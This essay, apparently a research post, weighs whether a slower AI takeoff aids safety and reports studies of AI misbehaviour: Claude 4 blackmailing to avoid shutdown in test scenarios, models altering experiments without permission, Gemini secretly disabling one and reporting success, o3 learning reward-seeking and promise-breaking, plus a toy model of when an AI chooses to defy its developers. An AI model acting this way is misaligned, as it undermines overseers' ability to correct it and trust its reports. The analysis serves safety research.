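The argument that a slower takeoff gives institutions time to respond depends most directly on speed. Passing a law or negotiating an inspection regime takes months or years, however large the jumps between AI systems are. But the time is useful only once officials are paying attention. One commenter on Raemon's post therefore tracks the period between senior officials realizing that AGI is approaching and the first AI systems that could take over. That period can be short even in a long takeoff.

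Correcting mistakes requires continuity as well as time. Barnett argues that dealing with problems as they come up is much more promising if each AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the ones that monitor it. A failure would then look more like a bad product launch, like that of Windows Vista, than a sudden seizure of power. But small improvements aren't enough, because if a hundred arrive in a week, nobody can investigate the first before the last is running.

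Warning shots depend even more on continuity. They require a system that is dangerous enough to fail visibly but too weak for the failure to be fatal, and a long takeoff with one enormous jump might never include such a system. Dangers also might not grow smoothly even if abilities do. Speed matters after the warning, when people need time to act on it.

How much extra time helps AI-assisted safety work depends on when it comes. An extra year may add little if it comes before AI can do useful research or after AI can take control.

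The objection that a slower takeoff makes AI matter earlier is about timelines. The worry that people get used to rising risk is mainly about continuity, since a ten-year takeoff with three large jumps would offer three obvious places to stop. The worry that dangerous AI will spread is about polarity, but speed also matters because a slower takeoff gives rivals more time to catch up. Gradual loss of influence also depends partly on speed, because a longer takeoff gives people more time to hand over work and decisions before superintelligence arrives, though the total handed over also depends on how much they hand over each year.

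| Argument | Variable that does most of the work | Does it survive as an argument about speed? |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to correct mistakes | Speed and continuity | Yes, if the jumps are small |
| More warning shots | Continuity | Partly: speed sets the time to react |
| More institutional response | Speed | Yes, once officials are paying attention |
| More AI-assisted safety work | Speed at a particular stage | Yes, if the time comes when AI can help safely |
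| AI matters earlier | Timelines | No: it assumes a fixed date for superintelligence |
| Dangerous AI spreads to more actors | Polarity | Yes, if rivals can use the time to catch up |
| People get used to rising risk | Continuity | Mostly no |
| Humans gradually lose influence | Speed and the rate at which people hand over control | Yes, if the handover continues throughout takeoff |

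## Does a slower takeoff give more chances to correct mistakes?

Correcting an AI system takes four steps: someone notices a failure, researchers find its cause, the developer retrains the system, and testers check that the failure is gone. A slower takeoff leaves time for more of these correction cycles, so it gives more chances to correct mistakes unless the cycles get longer too.

Each step in correcting a mistake takes time. A failure may not show up until many people have used the system, and one of them has to recognise it as a failure. Finding the cause usually means training several models on different data and comparing them. A fix may have to wait for the next big training run. Checking the fix requires tests that the developer didn't use while making it, because otherwise the model may only have learned to pass the tests.

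### How many cycles fit into a takeoff

Suppose some measure of capability rises a hundredfold during takeoff, at a steady percentage rate. If takeoff spans *N* cycles, capability grows by a factor of 100^(1/*N*) in each.

| Length of takeoff | Length of cycle | Number of cycles | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 3 months | 6 | 2.15 times |
| 60 months | 3 months | 20 | 1.26 times |
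| 18 months | 1 month | 18 | 1.29 times |
| 60 months | 1 month | 60 | 1.08 times |

Growth per cycle matters because by the time a fix is ready, the newest system is stronger than the one that failed. With three-month cycles, the newest system is more than twice as capable as the failed one in the 18-month takeoff, but only about a quarter more capable in the 60-month one. A fix is more likely to work on a system that resembles the one it was made for, though we can't tell from this arithmetic how big a gap is too big.

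Assuming steady growth favors the fast takeoff. If AI research accelerates, the last tenfold rise might take only the last quarter of the period. The 18-month takeoff would then have one and a half cycles during that rise, with growth of about 4.6 times per cycle. The 60-month takeoff would have five, with growth of about 1.6 times per cycle.

AI can also shorten the correction cycle. An 18-month takeoff with one-month cycles has almost as many chances for correction as a 60-month takeoff with three-month cycles. If AI made both capability research and every step of correction ten times faster, an 18-month takeoff with three-month cycles would shrink to under two months but still contain six cycles, so the speedup would not change the number of corrections.

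But some steps probably won't speed up that much. If one month of the three is spent waiting for the failure to appear in ordinary use, and AI does the other two months' work ten times faster, the cycle still takes 1.2 months. The shortened takeoff then has time for one full cycle instead of six.

### Three recent corrections

The quickest recent correction took days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began replacing it with an earlier version on 28 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Restoring an earlier version takes much less time than finding a cause and retraining, but it works only if the failure has done no irreversible harm.

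The next problem was less serious but took longer to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. It didn't seem alarming, and they found the cause only after GPT-5.4 made it worse. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit had spread to responses without it.

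OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. That was about four months after the first clear sign, though for some of that time nobody was urgently looking for the cause. The goblins returned in GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress them. So a developer can understand a problem and still release another model that has it, if training runs overlap with the work of correcting it.

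Anthropic's case was more serious. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had given the models little guidance on how to behave when they could use tools and act on their own.

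Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well and improved behaviour in a wider range of situations.

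Anthropic used the narrow kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader fix. Claude 4 came out in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, so the narrow fix took about four months and the broader one about six. An 18-month takeoff would have room for three six-month cycles.

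Opus 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the original tests, but researchers found other failures when they looked for them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put twelve models from several companies in a fictional AI laboratory and had each help with an experiment that it might object to. Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11.

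Openly interfering with an experiment is different from blackmail, so this isn't quite a relapse. The rates are also a poor guide to how often models misbehave in real use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the result shows that a perfect score on the old tests proves little.

### Will companies fix the problems anyway?

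More chances to correct mistakes help only if someone does the work of correcting them. Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work…*, argues that in a slow takeoff companies will do much of that work, because many alignment problems will first appear in weaker systems as ordinary problems that a company must fix to make its product useful. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about it do most of the alignment research.

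In a slow takeoff, safety researchers should try to predict which problems companies will neglect and work on those. Shlegeris had seen some techniques, such as using one AI to help judge another's answers, as proposals from safety researchers, but he came to think that companies would use simple versions of them anyway.

The flattery and goblin cases fit this well, because users complained and OpenAI responded. The blackmail case fits less well, because Anthropic found it in its own safety assessment. A company that only responded to customer complaints might never have found it.

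The economics blogger Nicholas Decker takes a similar view of alignment but draws a different conclusion about slowing down. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, he compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. He doubts that a pause for alignment research would achieve much, because he thinks researchers won't find anything deep without working with the systems.

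If he is right, the extra time should come with new systems to study. But research doesn't necessarily stop when new models stop arriving. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the base models underneath them, and learned a lot about which kinds of safety training carry over to new situations. Decker's comparison with aviation also assumes that failures are hard to miss, which is true of plane crashes but may not be true of AI failures.

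### The air conditioner

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the problems that matter most are the ones people miss. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds…* (Wentworth, 2022) starts with a portable air conditioner that customers rated 4.7 out of 5. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm outdoor air into the house through every gap. A second hose would largely solve this by bringing in outdoor air to carry off the heat, without letting that air mix with the air in the room.

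The single-hose machine does cool the room overall, but inefficiently. People feel cold air when they stand in front of it and conclude that it works. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the incoming air, even among those from unhappy customers. If buyers don't see a defect, the manufacturer has little reason to fix it, and waiting a few more years won't make them see it. Regulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a regulator also has to notice the defect.

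Wentworth expects the same with AI. Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, and when raters mistake a bad answer for a good one, training rewards the model for it. He thinks people will fix the faults they can see whether or not takeoff is slow, and the faults that look like good behaviour will remain. He concludes that a slower takeoff doesn't make alignment much easier, at least not by giving people more rounds of trial and error.

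Wentworth argues that a very capable AI could hide even disastrous faults. Such faults are obvious in air conditioners, he says, because manufacturers can only do so much to make a bad product look good. An AI could put far more effort into appearances, to the point of making the whole world look wonderful while hiding problems with almost everything in it.

His later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), adds that correction can itself hide problems. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may fix some errors, but they can also make the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings hides problems in the same way. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could easily become a bomb. The generator works in every test, so more testing doesn't prompt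 the question.

The flattery case partly supports his view. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly "off", but the company launched it because users had responded well in trials comparing it with another version. However, other users noticed the flattery almost at once, though a subtler kind might have lasted longer.

### Would more time reveal hidden problems?

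Wentworth's readers argued about the air conditioner. Christiano first estimated that using one hose reduced efficiency by 25 to 30 percent, and after a long exchange he and Wentworth agreed on about 40 percent as the best estimate on paper. That is a big loss, but plenty of people already knew about it. US efficiency standards accounted for the incoming air, and buying guides discussed it.

Wentworth found that the official rating gave 80 percent of its weight to a test with outside air only 3°F warmer than inside air, which makes the defect look small. So this was partly a failure to act on a known problem. The example is weaker evidence than it seemed that nobody notices defects, but it hardly shows that noticing them is enough to get them fixed.

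A better reply is that some problems take longer to find than others. One commenter pointed out that people will be actively searching for faults in AI, unlike someone who just wants a cool room, and may find in months what they missed in weeks. Wentworth answered with a toy model in which a group can eventually find 80 percent of a system's problems but will never think to look for the other 20 percent. The group finds half of the findable problems in the first week, half of the remaining findable ones in the next two weeks, half of what is then left in the next four, and so on.

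On these numbers, the group finds 79.0 percent of all problems in 18 months and 79.7 percent in 60, so the longer takeoff barely helps it find more. But the result depends on how long the group takes to find the first half. If that takes six months instead of a week, the group finds 60 percent in 18 months and about 73 percent in 60.

The benefit of a longer takeoff also depends on how many of the problems are fatal. Suppose there are three, each as hard to find as a typical problem. With the slower search, the chance of finding all three rises from about 22 percent in the short takeoff to 38 percent in the long one. If there are thirty, the chance that all of them are findable is about 0.1 percent, however long the takeoff lasts.

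Wentworth and the commenter seem to disagree mainly about whether people could find every fatal problem. The commenter's argument needs only some chance that they could, since more time would then help. Wentworth thought it would take "one hell of a miracle" for every fatal problem to be findable. He expects people to notice nearly all problems within minutes or not at all, depending on whether they know the right question to ask.

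Another commenter objected that if nobody notices a problem for six months, this suggests only that it typically takes a year or more to notice, not that nobody ever will. Wentworth's example of leaded petrol supports this, because people did discover the harm, though it took decades. But a problem that takes decades to find would also go unnoticed throughout a five-year takeoff.

The blackmail case is some evidence against the all-or-nothing view. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that the assessment found several problems. Anthropic had got better at looking for faults, but testers can find only those they think of or happen to come across while looking for something else. In one run that Lynch and colleagues describe, for example, Gemini secretly disabled the experiment and reported that it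 had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project leader, played by another AI, asked whether the summary had left out any local changes.

Wentworth also assumes that people will fix obvious problems. One reader objected that pandemics are an obvious problem with some obvious remedies that people still haven't adopted, and Wentworth accepted the point. This objection weakens his case for ignoring takeoff speed, since developers who are slow to fix even visible faults would benefit from more time. It also weakens Shlegeris's hope that companies will fix such faults.

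Wentworth does think researchers could use extra time to develop mathematical tools that reveal what is happening inside an AI, including problems that its behaviour would never show. But he doesn't think they need many experiments on weak AI systems to do it. If he is right, a year during takeoff is about as useful as a year beforehand, so there is little reason to prefer a longer takeoff to a later one.

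*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers what a very careful team might achieve by trial and error. The team starts with a fairly powerful AI trained to accept correction and watches it closely. The essay's rough guesses are that a jump in capability has a 25 percent chance of ruining the effort, deception a 50 percent chance, and the team's confusion about what it wants a 70 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the team has about an 11 percent chance of success.

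Wentworth replied that the training would reward the AI for seeming to search its own mind for problems, whether or not it did, and that people who rely on such indirect signs usually aren't measuring what they think they are. That is a good reason to distrust any single test, but it doesn't show that several different tests would all fail together. The 11 percent is a guess for one careful team and isn't tied to a particular length of takeoff, so we can't use it to estimate how much an extra year would help.

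I think the extra cycles are clearly worth having for problems people can see, and possibly for some they can't see yet. But if developers train against every test they have, more cycles could make things worse, because each one removes more of the visible signs of trouble. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the narrow fix carried this risk because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. They could tell this only because they had other tests they hadn't trained on.

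## Do the dangers grow as smoothly as the capabilities?

Correcting today's AI systems makes later ones safer only if today's systems already show the dangers. Smooth progress in capabilities doesn't guarantee that they do. An AI could improve a little each month and behave well throughout, then turn dangerous after one more improvement of the usual size. In that case, a slower takeoff would mostly give people more time to study systems that don't show the problem.

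### Loss, ability and danger

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it trains on. It falls so regularly as developers add data and computing power that they can forecast it before a training run starts. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) cites these "scaling laws" as a sign that AI progress has been fast but fairly predictable.

But no one can tell from a forecast of the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones had. On some tests, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. A year later, as EA Crux Project's *Sharp Left Turn* recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps might come from how researchers measured the abilities.

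Suppose every question on a test has a ten-digit answer, and an answer gets credit only if all ten digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 70 percent to 80, 90 and then 99 percent, its score rises from 3 percent to 11, 35 and then 90 percent. The model improved steadily, but its score makes the ability seem to have arrived late and all at once.

A better measure lets researchers see such an ability coming, but it doesn't make the result gradual. An AI that must get ten steps in a row right to escape from a company's computers is like the model with the ten digits. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, about one attempt in nine succeeds. At 99 percent, nine in ten do. Researchers who only counted escapes might have very little notice, though measuring the separate steps would give them plenty.

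How dangerously an AI behaves also depends on things other than ability, such as its goals and what it thinks it can get away with. So its behaviour could change suddenly even if every ability, properly measured, improved smoothly.

### How a small change could flip behaviour

Suppose an AI would gain 100 units of whatever it values by successfully defying its developers, lose 10 if they caught it, and gain nothing by obeying. If its chance of success is *p*, defiance is worth 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. At a 5 percent chance the AI expects to lose 4.5 by defying, and at 15 percent it expects to gain 6.5. A smooth rise from 5 to 15 percent therefore takes it from never defying to always defying, though at 8 percent it still behaves exactly like an AI that would never defy anyone.

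This assumes that the AI wants something defiance would get it, that the stakes stay the same as it grows stronger, that it knows its chance of success, and that it cares only about the average result. An AI that disliked risk might treat the prize as worth only 30 and hold back until its chance reached 25 percent. The flip would then come at a different point but would be just as sudden.

The AI also has to treat the choice as now or never. If it has a 10 percent chance of success today, defying is worth 1. If it expects a 15 percent chance next month, waiting is worth 6.5, so it should wait unless it thinks there is more than about an 85 percent chance that its developers will retrain or replace it first. In a fast takeoff, an AI has more to gain by waiting a month if it isn't retrained or replaced, but it may also expect a successor sooner.

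Real systems would probably not all change their behavior at the same time. One copy of a model might be closely monitored while another has access to a company's passwords. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly across situations, within 5 percentage points of the average.

| Average chance of success | Share that defy if all situations are alike | Share that defy if situations vary |
|---|---|---|
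| 5% | 0% | 9% |
| 7% | 0% | 29% |
| 9% | 0% | 49% |
| 11% | 100% | 69% |
| 13% | 100% | 89% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% |

Differences between models, such as how much each has to lose, would spread the change out in the same way. So would mistakes, since an AI that overestimates its chances will defy too early. But the mistakes have to differ, because if thousands of copies of one model share the same wrong estimate, they will all defy at the same time.

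How much a slower takeoff helps depends largely on this variety. If the average chance rises steadily from 5 to 15 percent during takeoff, and situations vary as in the table, some copies defy while others obey for about 16 months of an 18-month takeoff and about 55 months of a 60-month one. If all situations are alike, neither takeoff has such a period.

The penalty for failure also affects when the AI first defies. It does so once its chance of success passes *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 10, the AI first tries when its chance is about 9 percent, so its first attempts usually fail. If the loss is 900, it waits until it is 90 percent sure, and its first attempts usually succeed. An AI with little to lose is therefore likely to reveal its intentions, while one with a lot to lose behaves more like the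 AI in Yudkowsky's 2021 argument, which does nothing suspicious until it is confident of getting away with everything.

### The sharp left turn

The AI in this example has the same goals all along. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects a different problem, in which an AI's good behaviour breaks down as it becomes more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI will start to work very well in areas far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment won't carry over to them. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

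His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ape ancestors hunger and a liking for sex because these led to more descendants. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction and could have made it their explicit aim, but they invented condoms instead. The old drives no longer kept behaviour in line with reproduction once people had new options.

Soares gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Many kinds of training lead an AI to develop the same skills for thinking accurately and getting things done, because those skills are useful for almost any goal. There is no similar tendency for an AI to develop the particular goals its developers want. He imagines a company that concludes alignment was easy after training an AI to accept shutdown in video games and answer moral questions correctly. As the AI becomes more capable, it works out that being shut down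 would interfere with whatever goals it has, and the training to accept shutdown fails. This can happen without the AI improving itself. Soares points out that humans far surpassed other animals without ever rewriting their own brains.

The prediction is that skills carry over to new situations better than alignment does, and that this gap opens suddenly. The first claim could be true without the second. Anthropic's narrow fix for blackmail is a mild example, and researchers noticed its limits in time to use a broader fix in a later model. If the gap opens gradually, a slower takeoff gives researchers more chances to notice such limits and correct them.

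Soares does expect a sudden change. One objection is that someone would first have a slightly worse AI. He answers, much as Yudkowsky did in 2021, that natural selection also worked continuously and still produced a sudden jump with humans. MacAskill objects to this analogy in a passage quoted in *Max Harms's Shortform*. He points out that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximise their descendants in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. Harms, who works at MIRI, accepts this difference but expects more incompetence from the developers.

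Some also argue that alignment carries over further than skills do. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets out this argument and the opposing one. He traces the disagreement partly to how much each side expects people to supervise the AI, since constantly correcting an AI is very different from letting it act alone for months. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. In the discussion of his review, one participant argued that smooth progress lets developers learn from each generation of models and add whatever is missing to the training of the next, though recursive self-improvement without a human involved could undo this. A reply, which its writer admitted was uncharitable, likened this to saying that no sharp left turn has happened yet, so none ever will.

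It is hard to say what evidence would settle this in time. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He concedes that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably doubt him until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if he had a better technical understanding of intelligence, and might do so if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the levels beforehand. A slower takeoff would at least give people longer to look for such evidence.

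### Does humanity get only one try?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, relies less openly on a sudden change. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." They argue that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to defeat humanity. Those methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

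Collier answers that this assumes the final AI is so unlike earlier ones that studying them teaches us nothing. She says people get more than one try if progress is continuous. Mowshowitz (2025), in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports the same objection from MacAskill and denies that the book depends on a discontinuity. MacAskill pictures people aligning an AI a little below human level, then working with that AI to align a slightly stronger one, and so on.

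Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replies with an analogy to deflecting an asteroid. If astronomers discover one late, humanity may have only one chance to deflect it, because failure is fatal. That is true however much relevant experience the engineers have, and whether or not the asteroid resembles earlier ones. Similarly, what people learn from failures with weaker AI is about a related but easier problem. He also suggests that weak systems might not plot against their developers simply because plotting wouldn't get them anything yet, as in the threshold example.

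In another analogy from the debate, a ruler who fears a coup gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but every test of the general's loyalty before a certain day takes place when a coup would fail. Smooth growth doesn't remove the difference between those days and the later ones, when a coup could succeed, but it gives the ruler more time to find out what the general wants and to raise a second army.

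Collier made a version of that last point in the comments on Harms's post. Whether an AI can take over the world depends on the world as well as on the AI. She thinks there is a huge range of ability in which AI would surpass human experts but still couldn't overthrow humanity alone, partly because work such as bioengineering may need slow laboratory experiments. What happens in that range depends on how people respond, both on their own and working with AI. If she is right, extra time could raise the level of ability AI would need to take over, as well as delay the day it reaches that level.

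Much of the argument in the comments was about the book's fictional AI, Sable, which thinks for sixteen hours overnight and begins a plan that ends in takeover. Collier saw a radical jump, because Sable starts to think in a way that the company's monitoring tools can't follow. If Sable is just a stronger version of earlier models, she asked, why wouldn't the lessons from those models help contain it? One commenter replied that Sable benefits from three technical advances, about as many as there are between one real generation of models and the next, and that the book describes earlier AIs having similar thoughts.

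One answer to her question was that safeguards can fail without any jump in ability. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Another commenter imagined an honest AI with a humourless overseer. If the AI gradually develops a sense of sarcasm, its words may look the same to the overseer after their meaning has changed. Neither example shows that all safeguards will break at once, or that nobody will repair them. Companies could fix the Portuguese problem because it did limited harm.

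The exchange between Collier and Harms narrowed their disagreement but didn't end it. Collier withdrew her claim that the book needs a runaway intelligence explosion, but still held that the book can't show doom is certain without some radical jump. She would have agreed with a book that called the chance of everyone dying unacceptably high. Harms conceded that the book doesn't establish certainty. He thought their deeper disagreement was about how easily a misaligned superintelligence could take over, and the exchange ended there. MacAskill's exchange with Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Harms, left a similar disagreement unresolved. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that alignment work would fall short even with extra time and help from AI of roughly human level, and said he probably wouldn't respond further.

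Shlegeris identifies the missing step most precisely in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's methods, in today's world, would kill everyone. But he argues that by the time anyone builds it, powerful AI may have been around for a while, and researchers may have much more experience with AI that misbehaves with noticeably bad results. He says the book's argument depends on these differences not mattering, yet the book hardly discusses them.

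How much they matter depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and that it has already spent plenty of time there. Mowshowitz calls this a major source of hope. But he expects the period to last years rather than decades, and thinks that at the present pace people will still get only one real try.

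None of this is a reason to prefer a faster takeoff. Harms says that going slowly is broadly helpful, and he supports policies to slow AI down. The claim about a single try is relevant to whether a slower takeoff would be safe enough to go through with. A longer takeoff might raise the chance of success from 5 percent to 20 percent, and both sides could call that a large improvement but still disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at those odds.

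### Evidence from a training run

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 model offers some direct evidence about how one kind of danger grows. The model was trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. The danger is that the model may learn to seek high scores rather than to do what its developers want. Ordinary tests can't show which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

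Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and a leadership that prefers single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code the way it believes the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one.

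They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear and nearly steady on two of the four sets of tasks the researchers examined most closely, and weaker or mixed on the other two.

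To test the model's honesty, the researchers made it promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
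|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well, but a developer who saw only the right-hand column would think the model was becoming more honest, since it broke fewer promises. This resembles the threshold example, though it is milder. The late version's abilities were much the same in both columns, but a different belief about the grader was enough to make it usually break a promise it would otherwise usually keep. The underlying tendency seems to have grown gradually, so a slower takeoff would give researchers more opportunities to measure it, provided they use tests that can reveal it.

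These results come from one training run of one model, on short tasks, and four points are too few to rule out jumps between them. Other models may also change at different rates, so a curve measured on one company's model is a poor guide to another's. Højmark and colleagues tested two models whose training by the research group Redwood Research had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

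They also review signs of the same tendency in newer models. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. During training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning down. They also cite Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who found that awareness of being tested rises predictably with the size of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of these results, this one is closest to a smooth curve against scale, but it measures an ability that could help a model misbehave, not misbehaviour itself. METR did measure misbehaviour, but the models it compared differ in much more than size.

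Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to why they act, which makes such tests more important. But Højmark and colleagues aren't sure that their test will work on more capable models. A model might realise that someone had altered its beliefs and hide what it would otherwise have done. Models could get better at noticing this as they gain the abilities that make defiance worth trying, and the test might then stop working when researchers most need it.

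## Does a slower takeoff bring more and smaller failures before a catastrophe?

If tests stop revealing dangerous tendencies, people may first learn of them when an AI system does real damage. A slower takeoff leaves more time for such failures to happen while they are still survivable. But they make later systems safer only if people respond to them well.

### More months, more failures

Suppose there is a stage when AI can do serious damage but is too weak to take over, and that during this stage it causes one serious failure every 20 months on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through *t* months without one is e^(−*t*/20). So the chance of at least one failure is about 26 percent if the stage lasts 6 months and 83 percent if it lasts 36.

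This assumes that the number of failures depends on how much time passes, but it might depend on how many new models are released. If takeoff consists of ten models and each has a 3 percent chance of failing badly, the chance of at least one bad failure is about 26 percent whether the ten arrive over one year or five. Failures probably depend on both time and the number of models, since a new model brings new faults but some faults show up only after long use.

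The middling stage may also be only part of takeoff. If it takes up a third, it lasts 6 months in an 18-month takeoff and 20 months in a 60-month one, and the chance of a failure rises from 26 to 63 percent.

Extra months at this stage add danger of their own. If one serious failure in 50 were irreversible, the chance of such a disaster would rise from 0.6 percent over 6 months to 3.5 percent over 36. The longer stage is worth it only if the survivable failures lead people to cut the later risk by more than the roughly three percentage points it adds.

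### When does a failure count as a warning?

A visible, survivable failure reduces later risk only if people notice it, trace it to its cause, see it as a sign of a larger danger, and respond with measures that address that danger. If each of these steps happens 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, 24 percent of failures lead to a useful response.

| Length of middling stage | Chance of at least one serious failure | Chance of at least one that leads to a useful response |
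|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 7% |
| 18 months | 59% | 19% |
| 36 months | 83% | 35% |
| 60 months | 95% | 51% |

Even the table's figures may overstate how much repeated failures help in the long stages, because a government that misreads one failure will probably misread the next in the same way.

According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a convincing warning shot would show that an AI is both highly capable and clearly misaligned, for instance because it gets around security measures in a way that only an escape attempt would explain. Milder failures look too harmless to be convincing. The essay concedes that an AI capable of such a blatant act might already have caused a catastrophe in another way.

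To learn from a warning, people also need to have thought about the danger beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its writer drew conclusions from ChatGPT at once, after spending years working out what various AI abilities would imply. It argues that several earlier warnings failed because even the experts couldn't agree about what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that hardly anyone is planning what to do after a warning, especially an ambiguous one.

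### Would people respond?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was optimistic in a discussion of takeoff speeds around the time OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. He thought takeoff would very probably be slow enough that AI would cause real-world damage while there was still time to act. He said warnings could come even in the faster parts of takeoff, and that people would by then have adapted to the speed. He found it hard to describe what that would look like, because AI companies would have changed so much.

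Another participant worried that expecting warnings could be dangerous, and imagined a company with an AI the size of a human brain. Critics say the AI may already be deceiving its makers and may be able to take over. The company answers that there have been no warning shots, so any problems will be mild, and releases the AI.

Shah thought this scenario quite likely and said he would probably make similar arguments himself. Past tenfold increases in size hadn't changed AI's general ability enough to suggest that the next one would let it take over. He added that the stakes might still be a reason for caution.

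A period without serious failures can be better evidence of safety in a slow takeoff, because it can last longer. Suppose someone thinks today's AI is equally likely to be a dangerous kind that causes an average of 0.05 serious failures a month or a safe kind that causes none. After 6 months without a failure, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50 percent to 43 percent, and after 36 months it falls to 14 percent. But if dangerous AI hides until it can win, neither kind causes failures before then, and the chance stays at 50 percent however long takeoff lasts.

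Byrnes expected warnings but thought they might not be enough. In his threat model, a slow takeoff brings worsening accidents over some number of years and ends in irreversible catastrophe because people fail to coordinate to prevent it. One reader thought even this was too optimistic, because early systems would be too stupid to cause anything that people took as a warning, and their failures would seem like the crashes of self-driving cars. Later systems would be clever enough to wait until they could succeed. If that reader is right, the stage between the two could be short even in a long takeoff. Byrnes replied that by "accidents" he had meant mistakes by people, and that he was saying even twenty years might not be enough, not predicting that a takeoff would last that long.

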